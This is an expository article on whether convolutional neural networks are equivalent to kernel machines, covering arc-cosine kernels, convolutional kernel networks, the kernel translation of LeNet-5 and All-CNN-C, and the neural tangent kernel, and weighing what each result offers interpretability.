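# Convolutional neural networks as kernel machines, and what the equivalence offers interpretability

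## Convolutional networks, kernel machines and what "equivalent" can mean

A convolutional neural network, or ConvNet, classifies images by applying the same small filters at every position of the image, layer after layer. A kernel machine is a simpler model. It keeps its training examples, measures how similar a new input is to each of them, and predicts with a weighted sum of those similarities. The function that measures similarity is called the kernel.

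Kernel machines were once the most popular way to learn a rule from labelled examples. ConvNets and other deep networks (networks of many layers) then overtook them in accuracy, but mathematicians still understand kernel machines far better, so it would be useful if the two were equivalent. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer amounts to a Gaussian process, a statistical model built around a kernel, and others have since tied ConvNets to kernels in several ways. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) drew the boldest conclusion, that the link "greatly enhances the interpretability of deep network weights". Whether it does depends on what a person wants to understand and on what "equivalent" means, which varies a lot from one result to the next.

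### Inside a ConvNet

A small greyscale image is a grid of pixel brightnesses, say 32 by 32. A filter is a smaller grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the filter. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large number at a vertical edge with the bright side on the left, and roughly zero where the brightness is uniform.

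The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 image at 28 by 28 positions, so the output is a 28 by 28 grid showing where the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and produces one such grid for each.

A nonlinearity and a pooling step usually follow. The nonlinearity changes each number by a fixed rule; the most common rule, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Pooling then averages the numbers in small neighbourhoods, perhaps 2 by 2, so that a pattern shifted by a pixel gives nearly the same result. The network often also drops every second position to reduce computation, which leaves a 14 by 14 grid.

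The next layer repeats these steps, using the grids from the layer below as its image. In the example, a 3 by 3 patch in the second layer depends on a 10 by 10 area of the original image, and after several more layers a single number can depend on most of the image. A linear classifier at the top turns the last set of numbers into a label.

The filters' weights start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them. The computer works out how the error on the training examples would change with each weight (the gradient), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because nobody designs the filters, people have to find out afterwards what they respond to.

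### Inside a kernel machine

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define a kernel as a function k of two inputs for which

k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

Here Φ is the feature map, which turns each input into a possibly infinite list of numbers. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The feature space is the space that contains these lists.

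A similarity function qualifies as a kernel if it meets two conditions for every finite set of inputs. The square table K of similarities between every pair of inputs, called the Gram matrix, must be symmetric, and the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ cannot be negative for any choice of numbers c₁, c₂ and so on. Any function that meets both conditions has a feature map, even if no one has written the map down.

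A simple example is the square of the ordinary inner product. For inputs with two entries, expanding (x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² gives a feature map with the entries x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂². For a 32 by 32 image, the same kernel has over a million such features, but computing it takes only one inner product of two 1,024-entry vectors and one squaring. Computing a kernel without computing its features is known as the kernel trick. The Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, has an infinite-dimensional feature space.

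Learning with a kernel means choosing a function f on that space. Kernel ridge regression chooses the f that makes the squared errors on the training examples small, plus a penalty λ times the squared size of f, which discourages wild functions. The search covers an infinite-dimensional space and sounds hopeless. The representer theorem rescues it: the best f always has the form

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x),

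with one term for each training example. The reason is short. Any candidate f splits into a part made of kernels centred on the training points and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the predictions for the training points, but it does add to the penalty, so the best f has no remainder. Only the n weights are left to find, and for ridge regression a single formula gives them: α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y is the list of training labels and I the identity matrix.

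Take two training points whose similarity to each other is 0.5 and to themselves 1, with labels 1 and −1, and set λ to zero. The weights must satisfy α₁ + 0.5α₂ = 1 and 0.5α₁ + α₂ = −1, which gives 2 and −2. A new point arrives with similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.4 to the second. Its score is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the machine puts it in the first class. (With λ at 0.5 the weights would shrink to 1 and −1, and the score to 0.4.)

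The score is the sum of just two terms, +1.6 from one stored example and −0.8 from the other. People hope to carry this transparency over to ConvNets. But the explanation refers only to whole examples. If the points are photographs, the sum doesn't show whether the new one resembles the first because of a curve, a colour or the background.

Ordinary kernels also do not account for how pixels are arranged, which matters a great deal in images. Hofmann and colleagues point out that Gaussian and polynomial kernels (including the squared inner product) return the same values when the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. A ConvNet trained on the shuffled images would lose the advantage of its design, because neighbouring pixels would no longer belong together. To match a ConvNet, a kernel must also work from patches.

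### Two vocabularies

The word "kernel" has two meanings here, because programmers also use it for the small array of weights that a ConvNet slides over an image. It is clearer to call that array, which the network learns, a filter, and to keep "kernel" for the similarity function, which is a rule for comparing any two inputs. The two are related, because the inner product of a filter with a patch is the simplest kernel, the linear one, applied to the filter and the patch as if both were inputs.

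"Feature map" also has two meanings. Jones, Roulet and Harchaoui (2019), in *Kernel-based Translations of Convolutional Networks*, note that it means the grid of responses from a single filter in writing on ConvNets, and the function Φ in kernel theory.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, use "feature" on its own in yet another sense, to mean a property of the input that the network's internal activity tracks. The best-known account for a ConvNet is *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They studied individual neurons in Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. A neuron here is one filter's response after the nonlinearity. They claimed that most neurons, or failing that most of the useful weighted combinations of neurons in a layer (which they call directions), respond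 to something a person can name.

In the early layers they found neurons for edges and curves. Each curve neuron responds to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together these neurons cover all orientations. The evidence for the curve neurons is unusually good. When the researchers generated an image to excite one as strongly as possible, the image contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead.

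The weights between neurons also made sense. The positive weights from an early, cruder curve neuron to a later one of the same orientation lie along a curve themselves, so the later neuron responds to small pieces of curve arranged along a larger one. Early neurons of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues call such a group of features, together with the weights between them, a circuit.

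A more elaborate circuit, four layers deep, recognizes dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later set of neurons responds to either. The network could have simply looked for fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found the more orderly solution. This build-up of complex features from simple ones, from edges to curves to dog heads, is called the feature hierarchy.

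Other researchers had argued instead that such networks respond mostly to texture, and a neuron for dog-like fur is hard to tell from a neuron for dogs if one looks only at photographs of dogs. Olah and colleagues themselves reported neurons that fit no single description, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The field has since moved away from single neurons for this reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activity, such as a direction, that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour tied to it. Researchers still use the term loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things they call features.

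Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that interpretability still lacks a theory that formally defines features and predicts when they will appear. Much of kernel theory's appeal is that it defines features exactly, but the word has a different meaning there. A feature in kernel theory is an entry in the list Φ(x), and a person need not be able to recognize it. For example, the product of pixel 17 and pixel 802 is a feature of the squared kernel.

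Worse, the kernel does not determine what the entries are. Rotating the whole feature space changes the entries of the list but preserves every inner product, and therefore every kernel value and prediction. Hofmann and colleagues give two different feature maps for the same polynomial kernel, one a list of products and the other a space of functions. Calling something a curve detector makes a claim about one direction in one layer, and a kernel alone does not single out any direction. Finding one requires something more, such as the data or the weights of the network the kernel came from.

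### Three claims under one word

The claim that ConvNets are equivalent to kernel machines could mean any of three things, and only one of them is about a particular trained network, such as a researcher's copy of Inception-v1.

Equivalence could mean that a ConvNet's layers can be rebuilt out of kernels. Jones and colleagues treat a layer of filters plus nonlinearity as an approximation to a kernel between patches, with more filters giving a better approximation. They then construct a convolutional kernel network layer by layer to match a given ConvNet. The result is a second model with its own filters, which also have to be trained by gradient descent. Their evidence for equivalence is that the two models reach similar accuracy. This offers some reasons for design choices that engineers had mostly made by trial and error, such as how many filters to use. But two models can assign the same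 labels using different features, so equal accuracy doesn't show what the original network had learned.

Equivalence could also mean that an infinitely wide network trains as a machine with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel when a small change to the network's parameters would affect its outputs on both in a similar way. In a network of finite width, such as Inception-v1, this similarity shifts during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows that it shifts less and less as the layers widen, and that in the limit the trained network's prediction matches that of kernel regression, given by the formula in the two-point example with λ set to zero. The paper proves this for sufficiently wide fully connected networks, which have no filters or patches, and works out how to compute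 the corresponding kernel exactly for ConvNets. The kernel depends on the architecture and not on the labels, so it can be written down before training starts.

"Equivalent" could also mean that any network trained by gradient descent can be rewritten after training as a sum over its training examples. Domingos's proof of this assumes infinitely small training steps, but the result applies at least approximately to the actual trained network. Its kernel, called the path kernel, adds up the tangent kernel along the path the parameters took during training, so computing it requires a record of the training run as well as the finished network.

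However, Domingos mentions in a remark after the proof that the weights on the training examples depend on the input that the network is scoring. In the two-point example, the weights 2 and −2 were the same for every new point. If the weights can change with each new point, a weighted sum can reproduce any score, as long as at least one similarity is not zero. So the form of the equation proves very little by itself, and what it shows about the network depends on where the weights come from.

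The three are easily confused because all of them end in a sum of kernel values, but they differ in whether training changes the kernel, which is the point that matters most to interpretability. Training changes the kernel in the rebuilt network, by adjusting the filters, but not in the infinitely wide one. In the rewritten network, the kernel reflects whatever change took place. Domingos nonetheless concludes that deep learning relies on predefined features, "namely the gradients of a predefined function", and doubts that it discovers new representations. Much of the apparent conflict between this conclusion and the curve detectors and dog heads comes from the two senses of "feature". Even if the function is predefined, its gradients at the end of training depend on the learned weights, and the curve detectors are in those weights.

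How much the tangent kernel changes during training also depends on the size of the starting weights. In the two-layer networks that Kunin and colleagues analyse, very large starting weights lead to the kernel regime, in which the tangent kernel barely changes. With very small starting weights, the error stays flat for long stretches and drops sharply each time the network learns a new feature.

### Four tests

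An equivalence can be true and still be of no use to someone who wants to understand a network. One can put the same four questions to each of these results:

1. Does it name features that a person can recognize?
2. Does it locate them in the network?
3. Does it predict what will happen if someone changes them?
4. Does it work at the scale of current models?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that an explanation should be faithful to the computation, understandable to people and broad enough to carry over to new examples, and that meeting only two of these criteria is not enough. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions. Two of them, whether a finding survives a change of random seed and how much of the behaviour it accounts for, go beyond the four questions and are worth checking when a result looks too clean.

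In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the content of a representation, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and its vehicle, the part of the system that carries the content. Researchers can identify one without the other. They can establish that a network distinguishes curves without knowing where it does so, or isolate a direction that clearly matters without knowing what it represents. A kernel computed from the network's inputs and outputs could match all of the network's predictions without revealing either content or vehicle.

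Prediction is the hardest of the four to fake. Olah and colleagues hold their own work to the standard that someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when its weights change. *Zoom In* describes a strong version of this test, in which researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) carries out the test and finds that the handmade neurons respond much as the learned ones do across a range of radii and orientations. Weaker evidence is easily mistaken for this kind of predictive understanding. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let someone steer the sentiment of a model's output, or play a part in the model's own judgment of sentiment, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these claims need different tests.

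A breakdown by training example shows exactly how much each example contributes to a kernel machine's score, but it can be a poor guide to what would happen if the examples were different. In the two-point example, the second training point contributed −0.8 to the score. Removing that term from the sum would give 1.6, but refitting the machine without the point lowers the weight on the first point from 2 to 1, so the score stays at 0.8. The new point's similarity to the deleted point (0.4) equals its similarity to the first point (0.8) times the similarity between the two training points (0.5), so the deleted point had added no information about the new one.

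A Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of training examples, so a modest set of 50,000 images produces 2.5 billion entries. Frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time, learn from far more data, and developers now build them mainly on transformers rather than ConvNets.

The circuits approach is also hard to scale. It does well on naming, locating and prediction for the curve neurons, but Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Neurons with several meanings multiply the work. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Better tools have since helped, but according to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits in language models explain how the model produced a single token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour over longer stretches of text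 remains hard to trace.

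## LeNet-5 and All-CNN-C rebuilt as kernel networks

Even before training, a large enough layer of random filters in a ConvNet approximates a kernel. Most attempts to rebuild ConvNets with kernels start from this fact.

### A kernel from random filters

A random filter w followed by a ReLU responds to a patch x with the inner product w·x, or with zero if that is negative. The product of its responses to two patches, x and y, is positive only if both responses are positive, so the average of this product over many random filters measures how alike the patches are. This average is also a kernel, because it is (up to scaling) the inner product of the list of all the filters' responses to x and the list of their responses to y.

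Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, calculated this average for infinitely many filters whose weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With the average doubled, so that a patch of length 1 has a similarity of 1 to itself, the result is

k(x, y) = (1/π) ‖x‖ ‖y‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and θ is the angle between the patches. This is the arc-cosine kernel of order 1. The arc-cosine kernel of order 0 belongs to a cruder nonlinearity, the step function, which outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 for the rest. It equals 1 − θ/π and ignores the patches' lengths.

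Two patches of two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), make the formula easy to check. They are perpendicular, so their ordinary inner product is 0. A filter (w₁, w₂) responds to the first patch with the positive part of w₁ and to the second with the positive part of w₂. These responses are independent and each averages 0.399, so their product averages 0.159. Doubling that gives 0.318, which matches the formula's value of 1/π at 90 degrees. The similarity is above zero because the ReLU never outputs a negative number, so there are no negative products to cancel the positive ones.

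A second layer of random filters takes the outputs of the first as its input. Cho and Saul showed that the same formula applies, with θ now the angle between the first layer's outputs. For the two perpendicular patches, the cosine of that angle is 0.318, so the angle is about 71 degrees and the formula gives (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π, or 0.494. A third layer would give 0.605. With enough layers, every pair of patches has a similarity close to 1 and the kernel can no longer distinguish them. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016) found in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* that the kernels of fully connected networks degenerate at great depth whatever the nonlinearity.

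The arc-cosine kernels worked well at moderate depth. Cho and Saul tried them in support vector machines, a standard type of kernel classifier, on two sets of 28 by 28 images that other researchers had designed for comparing deep networks with kernel machines. The first task was to tell wide rectangles from tall ones. The arc-cosine kernels misclassified 22.36 to 25.64% of the test images, depending on the number of layers and the nonlinearity, compared with 24.04% for a Gaussian kernel and 22.50% for a deep belief network, an early kind of deep network. The second task was to recognize convex shapes. The arc-cosine kernels misclassified 17.15 to 20.51%, compared with 19.13% for the Gaussian kernel and 18.63% for the deep belief network.

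These kernels compare whole images using only lengths and angles, so like the Gaussian kernel they ignore how the pixels are arranged. Daniely and colleagues removed this limitation with a method that builds a kernel from the connections of any given network. At each unit, they average the kernels of the units that feed into it, then apply the formula for that unit's nonlinearity. In a ConvNet, a unit's inputs come from one patch, so the kernel depends on which pixels are neighbours.

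In their example, each input is a string of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the learner may only use functions whose size is within a limit slightly above n. Under the fully connected kernel, the product of any two of the numbers fits within the limit, but a product of three or more does not. Under a kernel with one convolutional layer, the limit allows any function of a run of adjacent numbers, however complicated, as long as the run is a little shorter than the logarithm of n and the function takes the same value when every sign flips. The convolutional kernel can therefore express complicated local patterns that the fully connected kernel cannot express within the same limit.

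A real layer has a limited number of filters, so its average is an estimate. For ReLU networks, Daniely and colleagues proved that the number of filters needed grows with the square of the depth and the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many filters.

All this describes a network before training, when its filters are random. Averaging over trained filters also gives a kernel, but a different one. Suppose training sets the second weight of every filter in the two-pixel example to zero. No filter then responds to (0, 1), so the similarity of the two patches falls from 0.318 to 0. The arc-cosine formula no longer applies, and computing the new kernel requires knowing the trained filters.

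### Convolutional kernel networks

In *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014) worked in the opposite direction, choosing a kernel for comparing images and then looking for a network that would compute it.

Their kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other and adds up the results. A pair of patches contributes much to the sum only if the two look alike and lie in roughly the same place. In a layer that halves the resolution, their settings give patches one pixel apart a position weight of 0.88 and patches six pixels apart a position weight of 0.01. A second layer repeats the comparison on patches of the first layer's output, so it covers larger areas and tolerates larger shifts.

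Computing this kernel exactly was infeasible even for about 10,000 images, so the researchers looked for a small set of filters whose responses to two patches have an inner product close to the kernel value. They fitted the filters to 300,000 pairs of patches without labels. The nonlinearity came from the mathematics. If u is the inner product of a filter and a patch, both of length 1, the response is proportional to exp(2(u − 1)/σ²), where σ sets how strict the comparison is. The response is close to zero for a poor match and rises steeply for a good one, much like the ReLU. The result is an unusual kind of ConvNet called a convolutional kernel network (CKN).

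Some of its filters are easy to recognize. In one experiment, Mairal and colleagues started with random noise and fitted 256 filters to 12 by 12 patches of natural images. Of these, 197 became small striped patterns that respond to edges, each with its own position and orientation. The other 59 were harder to interpret. The fitting used no labels, so edge filters in the first layer of a ConvNet may reflect little more than how small patches of photographs look. They are weak evidence that the network has learned anything specific to its task.

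A support vector machine then classified images from the CKN's output. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best version had an error rate of 0.39%. When trained on only 300 labelled digits, one version had an error rate of 4.15%, compared with 7.18% for a ConvNet. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, two CKNs combined reached 82.18% accuracy, while the best other method in the comparison reached 88.32%.

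In *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, Mairal (2016) then trained the filters with labels, using gradient descent through all the layers as in an ordinary ConvNet. This brought the error on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. Mairal also replaced the earlier approximation with a projection called the Nyström method, which later CKNs have kept.

### The projection

The Nyström method describes a patch by its similarity to a few reference patches, which are the filters. If W is the table with one filter in each row, the description of a patch x is

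ψ(x) = k(WWᵀ)^(−1/2) k(Wx).

k(Wx) lists the kernel values between the patch and each filter. The network computes it by taking the inner product of each filter with the patch and applying k to the result, which is a convolution followed by a nonlinearity. k(WWᵀ) contains the kernel values between every pair of filters. Multiplying by its inverse square root corrects for overlap between similar filters, which would otherwise count the same information twice.

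Suppose there are two filters, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and a patch with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to them. The correction turns 0.8 and 0.4 into about 0.77 and 0.21. Their squares add up to 0.64, and the patch's similarity to itself is 1, so the two filters capture 64% of the patch's squared length. The rest lies in directions of the feature space that they do not cover, and more filters would cover more of it.

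The correction makes the outputs harder to interpret. The first output, 0.77, is 1.12 times the response to the first filter minus 0.30 times the response to the second, so it depends on both filters. Where a layer uses the linear kernel, the individual filters cannot even be identified from the kernel, because any six independent mixtures of the layer's six filters would give exactly the same similarities between patches.

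Without the projection, a kernel machine would have to store its training patches. Convex ConvNets come close to doing this. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) describes them with a kernel table that has a row and a column for every patch of every training image. Their training problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in an inferior solution, but the full table would be very large. A 32 by 32 image contains 784 5 by 5 patches, so the table for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would have about 1.5 quadrillion entries, whereas a CKN layer with 128 filters needs a 128 by 128 table.

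### Translating LeNet-5

Jones and colleagues set out to translate existing ConvNets piece by piece. Their main correspondences are as follows.

| In the ConvNet | In the CKN | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer | Projection onto the same filters at every position | exact |
| Fully connected layer | Projection of the whole image's representation at once | exact |
| No nonlinearity | Linear kernel | exact |
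| ReLU | Arc-cosine kernel of order 1 | exact |
| tanh | Arc-cosine kernel of order 0 | inexact |
| Average pooling | Averaging of neighbouring descriptions | exact |
| Local response normalization | Division of each patch by its length | inexact |

The "exact" beside the ReLU holds only for infinitely many random filters, not for a trained layer. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, but the translation treats it as a step function and uses the step function's kernel. Local response normalization divides each response by a measure of the responses around it, and its formula has adjustable constants that plain division by length lacks.

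LeNet-5, an early ConvNet for reading handwritten digits, takes a 32 by 32 greyscale image as input. Its first layer has six 5 by 5 filters and no nonlinearity, so its CKN counterpart uses the linear kernel. The CKN convolves the image with six filters, corrects for their overlap and produces six 28 by 28 grids. LeNet-5's second layer averages over 2 by 2 neighbourhoods, keeps every other position and applies tanh. The CKN averages in the same way, then applies the order-0 kernel to the six numbers at each of the 14 by 14 remaining positions. The reference points for this projection are fixed in advance, so this layer has no trainable parameters.

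The third layer has 16 filters, each covering a 5 by 5 patch of all six grids, and produces 16 grids of 10 by 10. The fourth averages and shrinks them to 5 by 5, again with the order-0 kernel. Each of the fifth layer's 120 filters covers all 16 grids in full, so the output is 120 numbers with no spatial layout. The sixth layer reduces these to 84, and a linear classifier picks one of ten digits. In all, the CKN has 60,630 filter weights to learn before the classifier, in arrays of the same shapes as the ConvNet's, so the translation removes none of them.

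### How the two versions compared

Jones and colleagues built CKN versions of three networks. They tested LeNet-5 and its simpler predecessor LeNet-1 on MNIST, and All-CNN-C, a deeper network with nine convolutional layers and ReLU activations, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network and its CKN with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 filters per layer.

On the LeNets, the CKN was more accurate than the ConvNet at almost every size. Its results ranged from 0.1% worse to 1% better, with both above 97% accuracy. On All-CNN-C, the CKN was 3 to 16% better, and the gap was narrowest at the smallest and largest sizes.

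If the CKN were the same model as the ConvNet in different notation, the two should perform about equally well, so something else must have differed to give the CKN a 16% lead. One possible difference is the training. The ConvNets started from random filters and learned by an ordinary form of gradient descent. The CKNs started from filters that a clustering algorithm had picked out of 10,000 patches per layer, and they learned by a new method that computes a nearly optimal final classifier at every step. In a separate test on the CKN version of All-CNN-C, this method finished 4% ahead of plain gradient descent at one network size and 40% ahead at another, where plain gradient descent seemed to have got stuck. Differences of that size could easily account for the CKN's lead.

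CKNs have no biases (constants that a network adds to its responses), so the researchers removed the biases from the ConvNets. They also left out dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and added a fully connected layer to both versions of All-CNN-C. These changes kept the comparison even, but the CKN was therefore compared with a reduced All-CNN-C rather than the published one.

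The largest departure is in the kernel. Jones and colleagues judged the arc-cosine kernels unsuitable for gradient training because they are not differentiable, so they used a Gaussian kernel on patches scaled to length 1 for the supervised runs. With their settings, its value is 1 for a perfect match between filter and patch, 0.06 for a perpendicular patch and 0.004 for an opposite one, so its shape is similar to the ReLU's. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for All-CNN-C, but the LeNets use tanh, which is negative for an opposite patch. The CKN that performed so well on MNIST therefore differs from the one that the layer-by-layer translation describes.

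The experiments support the claim that a network with a ConvNet's layout and kernel-based layers can classify small images at least as well as a stripped-down version of the original ConvNet, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

### Where the features come from

Comparing the CKNs before and after their filters are trained is more informative. Jones and colleagues first chose the filters by clustering, without labels, and trained only a classifier on top. On LeNet-1, these CKNs reached at least 98% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. On LeNet-5, they reached between about two thirds and 97%, depending on the number of filters, and on All-CNN-C only 44 to 59%.

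Within each comparison, the two CKNs had the same layout and number of filters, and differed mainly in whether labels were used to learn the filters. Using labels made little difference for digits in the simplest network, but accounted for roughly half of the final performance on photographs. Explaining why the trained network works requires knowing how the labels changed the filters, which the correspondence table does not cover.

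More filters can make up for some of the missing supervision. The two-layer CKNs of Mairal and colleagues reached 82% on CIFAR-10 without using labels to set their filters, but they had 800 filters in the top layer. Jones and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks an unsupervised CKN may need more than 16 times as many filters as a supervised one. An infinitely wide ConvNet with a fixed kernel is the extreme case, because its kernel does not depend on any particular choice of filters.

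The comparison is also evidence against the view that a layer's purpose is to approximate a kernel, since the best filters would then be those that approximate it most closely. The clustering algorithm chooses filters with roughly that aim. Supervised training then adjusts them to reduce classification error, and nothing in its objective keeps the approximation good. On All-CNN-C, this about doubled the accuracy. The network had to preserve the details of each patch that were relevant to the label, but it could lose the rest.

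Mairal includes the filters in the symbol for the kernel because each set of filters defines a different similarity between images. Once the filters are fixed, the classifier on top is a true kernel machine by the representer theorem. The same is true of any ordinary ConvNet with a penalized linear classifier as its last layer, because the inner product of two images' final representations is always a kernel. In both cases gradient descent produced the kernel, and understanding it requires studying the filters.

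Recent work on kernel layers still trains their parameters. *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks* (2026) argues that classical kernel methods make poor network layers because they centre their functions on training samples, whereas a layer needs a fixed number of parameters that training can adjust to the task. *KVNN* (2026) builds such a layer from polynomial kernels with learnable centres. In video recognition and image denoising, networks that used this layer in place of ordinary convolutions performed as well or better with fewer parameters. *Beyond Convolution* (2026), a survey of alternatives to convolution in image processing, includes CKNs. Engineers can use such layers without deciding what an existing ConvNet has learned.

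### Filter counts, pooling and warped images

The kernel view does give reasons for several features of a ConvNet's design, including the number of filters. A layer of random filters approximates its kernel more closely as filters are added, but going from 8 to 128 filters only cuts the typical error to a quarter. This explains why returns diminish as layers widen, though the explanation is less complete for trained filters, which also have to pick out what matters for the task. The Nyström projection usually needs fewer filters than random sampling for the same accuracy because it can choose them to suit the data.

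Pooling also has a clear interpretation. Two photographs of the same object rarely match pixel by pixel, so a useful similarity has to compare patches at slightly different positions. In the kernel of Mairal and colleagues, the width of the position weighting controls how far apart the patches may be, and the network approximates this weighting by averaging over neighbouring positions. A very wide weighting would make the kernel insensitive to position, while a very narrow one would compare only patches in identical positions. This interpretation is harder to apply to All-CNN-C, because its designers built it to show that pooling is unnecessary. It shrinks its grids by moving some filters two pixels at a time, and averages only at the end.

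Real images also stretch and bend. A face changes shape with expression, and no single shift maps one handwritten 7 onto another. A warp moves the content at each position u by a displacement τ(u), and if τ is the same everywhere, the image shifts. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013) measures a deformation by how smoothly τ varies, and so by how far the warp is from a shift. It recommends filters that cover only a small area, as a ConvNet's do, because within a small patch a smooth warp is nearly a shift, which pooling can absorb.

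Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, developed this into a theory for a multilayer kernel based on CKNs. They showed that the kernel's function space contains a large class of ConvNets. A ConvNet in that class is itself a function f in the space, with a size ‖f‖, called its norm. Because its score for an image x is the inner product of f with the feature vector Φ(x), a standard inequality limits how far the score can move when a warp turns x into x′:

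|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖.

The second factor on the right depends on the patch sizes and the pooling, and is the same for every network in the space, so training affects only the norm. If a warp moves the feature vector by 0.1 and the network has a norm of 5, the score can change by at most 0.5, but with a norm of 50 it could change by up to 5. Bietti and Mairal found that the norm also controls how well a network generalizes to new images, and extended the stability analysis to networks with the ReLU.

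This result can apply directly to a trained ConvNet, whereas the translation of LeNet-5 requires building a second model. But it reduces everything the network has learned to a single number, its norm. Two networks with the same norm get the same guarantee, even if one recognizes dogs by their snouts and the other by their fur.

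## The infinitely wide convolutional network and its fixed kernel

A convolutional kernel network has a limited number of filters, which must be chosen during training. This choice is unnecessary in a ConvNet with infinitely many random filters in every layer. Nobody can build such a network, but there are formulas for what it would predict after training.

### Random networks as Gaussian processes

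Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer before any training, when its weights are still random. Its output for an input x is a weighted sum of the responses of m hidden units,

f(x) = (v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₘhₘ(x)) / √m,

where hⱼ(x) is the response of unit j, and the output weights vⱼ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Every new draw of the weights gives a new function. When m is large, the output at a given x is a sum of many small independent terms, so over many draws it follows a bell curve too. The same holds jointly for the outputs at several inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process.

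In this limit, the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) completely describes the network. It equals the average of h(x)h(x′) over random hidden units, so it is a kernel. For ReLU units it is, up to scaling, the arc-cosine kernel of order 1.

The perpendicular patches (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0.318 under that kernel, so if a random network outputs 1 for (1, 0), the best guess for its output at (0, 1) is 0.318. To extend this guess to learning from examples, we discard every random function that disagrees with the training labels and average the rest. This average is the prediction of kernel regression with λ set to zero.

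Neal had circulated the idea in a technical report (Neal, 1994), where he concluded that networks need not be kept small to avoid overfitting. Williams then derived exact kernels in *Computing with infinite networks*, including one for an S-shaped nonlinearity. More than twenty years later, others extended the result to networks with many layers, and *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) extended it to ConvNets.

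### One step of gradient descent

The Gaussian process also describes a network trained by gradient descent, but only if the hidden layers keep their random weights and only the output weights are trained. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel for ordinary training, which changes every layer. This kernel can be derived from a single step of gradient descent.

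Let θ be the list of all the network's parameters, and let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes that give how fast the output at x changes with each parameter. Take the error to be half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and labels. One step of size η then changes the parameters by

Δθ = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples. If the step is small, the output at any input x changes by the inner product of ∇f(x) and Δθ, which is

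Δf(x) ≈ η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) Θ(x, xᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is a kernel because it is an inner product, with the list of slopes as its feature map. Each training example moves the output at x in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x.

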